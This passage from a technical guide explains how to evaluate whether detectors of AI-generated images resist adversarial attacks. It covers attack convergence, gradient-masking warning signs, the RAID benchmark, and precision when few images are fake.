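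To check that an iterative attack has run for enough steps, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number and confirming that the success rate doesn't rise. They report that white-box attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. Many detector studies use ten or fewer. Ten can be enough for attacks crafted on another model, because more steps tend to overfit the attack to that model. In the tests by Mavali and colleagues, going from 5 to 20 steps changed average AUC by less than a point. Those attacks were all transferred, so a white-box attack on the same detectors might still improve with more steps.

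An evaluation should count an attacker as successful on an image if any of the available attacks fools the detector. Suppose two attacks each fool a detector on 30% of images. An attacker who can try both succeeds on 30% of images if the attacks work on the same ones, and on 60% if they work on entirely different ones. The gap between individual and combined success can be much larger with many attacks. In the study by Mamede and colleagues, neither attack averaged more than 20% success over source models, but success averaged 96% when the attacker could use both attacks and the best of all 59 other detectors for each image.

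Finally, an attack may fail because of the software used to run it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine image classifiers and scored how close each came to the best result that any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. A simple check is to run the same code on an undefended detector. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the defended detector isn't evidence that the defence works.

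Forensic detectors have only two classes, but one of AutoAttack's four component attacks needs scores for at least three, so Mamede and colleagues left it out. They also changed the other three to target each detector's actual decision threshold. An unmodified attack might target a threshold of 0.5 when the detector uses 0.9, and would then waste computation or stop too soon.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

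Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. PGD can reach any input that FGSM can, so it should do at least as well.
- Attacks that don't use the detector's gradients succeed more often than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation succeed less than 100% of the time. Such an attacker could simply replace a fake with a real photograph.
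- Random sampling within the budget finds fooling inputs where the gradient attack found none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points.
- A larger budget doesn't increase success, even though it permits every change that the smaller one did.

If any of these signs appears, the developer should improve the attack before claiming robustness. The signs apply only to attacks that use the detector's own gradients. Hive's fake recall rose at the larger budget under an attack crafted on other models, so that rise isn't evidence of masking.

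A detector can show none of the five signs and still not be robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) observed that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the five signs don't cover every case of masking. Carlini and colleagues similarly warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item on their own, much longer checklist. The developer therefore still has to work out why existing attacks might fail on this detector and build one that wouldn't.

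### RAID as a quick screen

Building strong attacks takes skill and time. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) offer a quicker first test in *RAID*, a public set of adversarially perturbed images. They perturbed 4,800 real photographs and 19,200 images from four text-to-image models, designing each perturbation to fool seven detectors at once. Using three attacks at three perturbation budgets (8/255, 16/255 and 32/255) produced 216,000 attacked images. A developer can run a new detector on the clean and attacked versions and compare the AUC in less than an hour, without access to gradients.

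To check that the attacks transfer, Eddoubi and colleagues left each of the seven detectors out in turn and attacked it with perturbations crafted on the other six. With a limit of 16/255 per pixel, AUC fell to between 2% and 36%. Across the three limits tested, the attack lowered AUC by 65% to 87% of its clean value on average, compared with 10% to 16% for random noise with the same limits. They call this relative fall in AUC the "attack success rate", but it isn't the share of images that a detector misclassifies.

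They then tested nine detectors that had not been used to make the set. The table gives AUC in percent on the images attacked with PGD. The first four rows are simple classifiers that the team trained on top of existing networks, and the last five are published detectors.

| Detector | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 85 | 76 | 73 | 67 |
| DINOv2-Reg | 85 | 78 | 75 | 70 |
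| ViT-Tiny | 82 | 74 | 70 | 66 |
| CoDE | 89 | 72 | 65 | 59 |
| AIDE | 78 | 66 | 60 | 50 |
| Effort | 70 | 55 | 56 | 48 |
| D³ | 89 | 71 | 67 | 57 |
| OmniAID | 78 | 29 | 15 | 9 |
| DDA | 93 | 52 | 34 | 16 |

DDA had the best clean score but one of the largest drops under attack, so the frequency-matched pairs that help it recognise unfamiliar generators evidently don't make it resist attacks. In a small test of commercial services with 50 generated images, Sightengine detected 66% of the clean images and none of the attacked ones, while Hive's detection rate fell from 60% to 44%.

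A large drop in a detector's performance on RAID is strong evidence against a claim that it resists attackers, provided the claim covers perturbations of the size tested. Eddoubi and colleagues don't describe the perturbations as imperceptible, and those at 16/255 and 32/255 change the images measurably. A detector that fails only at 32/255 could still resist the smaller changes its developer had in mind.

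Passing is much weaker evidence, because the perturbations target seven other detectors. In the same study, perturbations crafted on any one of three CLIP-based detectors at 16/255 lowered the AUC of two convolutional detectors by at most 5.5%, but direct attacks on those two reduced their AUC to zero. Combining seven detectors makes such a false pass less likely, but a new detector may have weaknesses that none of the seven share.

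A detector can also pass falsely because of how it processes its input. When Eddoubi and colleagues shrank the attacked images to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged them again, the relative loss of AUC at 16/255 went from 55–98% to 3–61%, depending on the detector. A detector that shrinks its input might therefore do well on RAID, even though an attacker could include the shrinking when computing a new perturbation.

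RAID is also a static adversarial set, so a detector trained on its images could pass by recognising their perturbations. Even if the detector wasn't trained on them, whether it passes may depend on which part of the set the developer used. In the leave-one-out tests at 8/255, one of the other two attacks lowered AUC by 86% on average, compared with 71% for PGD. Eddoubi and colleagues describe good performance on RAID as "necessary, not sufficient" for robustness, so a pass justifies the effort of testing the detector with a white-box attack.

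### What happens when few images are fake

Most test sets contain about as many fakes as real files, but a platform that checks ordinary uploads may see very few fakes. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are fake, and a new training method raises recall on fakes from 80% to 95% but raises the false-alarm rate (the share of real images flagged as fake) from 1% to 5%.

| | Old method | New method |
| --- | --- | --- |
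| Fakes flagged, out of 100 | 80 | 95 |
| Real images flagged, out of 9,900 | 99 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are correct (precision) | 45% | 16% |
| Balanced accuracy | 89.5% | 95% |

Balanced accuracy improves by 5.5 points, but five out of six flags are now wrong. If π is the share of fakes, r is fake recall and f is the false-alarm rate, precision is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

When half the images are fake, the same two detectors have precisions of 99% and 95%, so a balanced test set hides the problem. When 1% are fake, the new detector catches 15 more fakes but raises 396 more false alarms. It is worthwhile only if missing a fake does more than 26 times as much harm as flagging a real image. With 95% recall, the new detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.2% to match the old one's precision.

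The fairest comparison sets the same false-alarm rate for both detectors in advance and measures how many fakes each one catches. Otherwise, adversarial training could seem to help when it has only shifted the scores towards "fake". If the new detector catches no more fakes than the old one at that rate, it offers no practical gain on clean files.

Mavali and colleagues' results for RobustCLIP show that a detector can gain accuracy while catching fewer fakes at a fixed false-alarm rate. On clean images, replacing ordinary CLIP with the 2/255 version raised accuracy from 80.9% to 82.7%, but the share of fakes caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 65.9% to 62.4%. The 4/255 version caught only 54.4% at that rate.

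Measuring a low false-alarm rate accurately also requires a large test set. If a detector wrongly flags 5 of 500 real images, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. If the detector catches 80% of fakes and 1% of all images are fake, its precision could be from about 26% to 71%. The real images also need to resemble those the platform receives, including photographs that phones and apps have already processed.

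### The least evidence for each claim

Resisting attacks and recognising unfamiliar forgeries are separate abilities, so evidence for one can't support a claim about the other.

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| "Resists this attack" | New examples of the attack, computed on the defended detector for both real and fake files, at several budgets and with enough steps that doubling them changes nothing. Recall for each class, clean and attacked. |
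| "Resists attackers" | The same tests within a stated threat model, plus attack families absent from training and an attack designed for this defence. Success counted per image over all attacks, and no unexplained signs of gradient masking. |
| "Detects unseen forgeries" | Clean fakes from forgery methods and datasets that played no part in training or tuning. A gain over matched controls in several runs, without lower real recall on new or harmlessly processed photographs. |
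| "Works better in practice" | Higher fake recall at a false-alarm rate fixed in advance, measured on enough realistic files. Precision at the expected share of fakes. |
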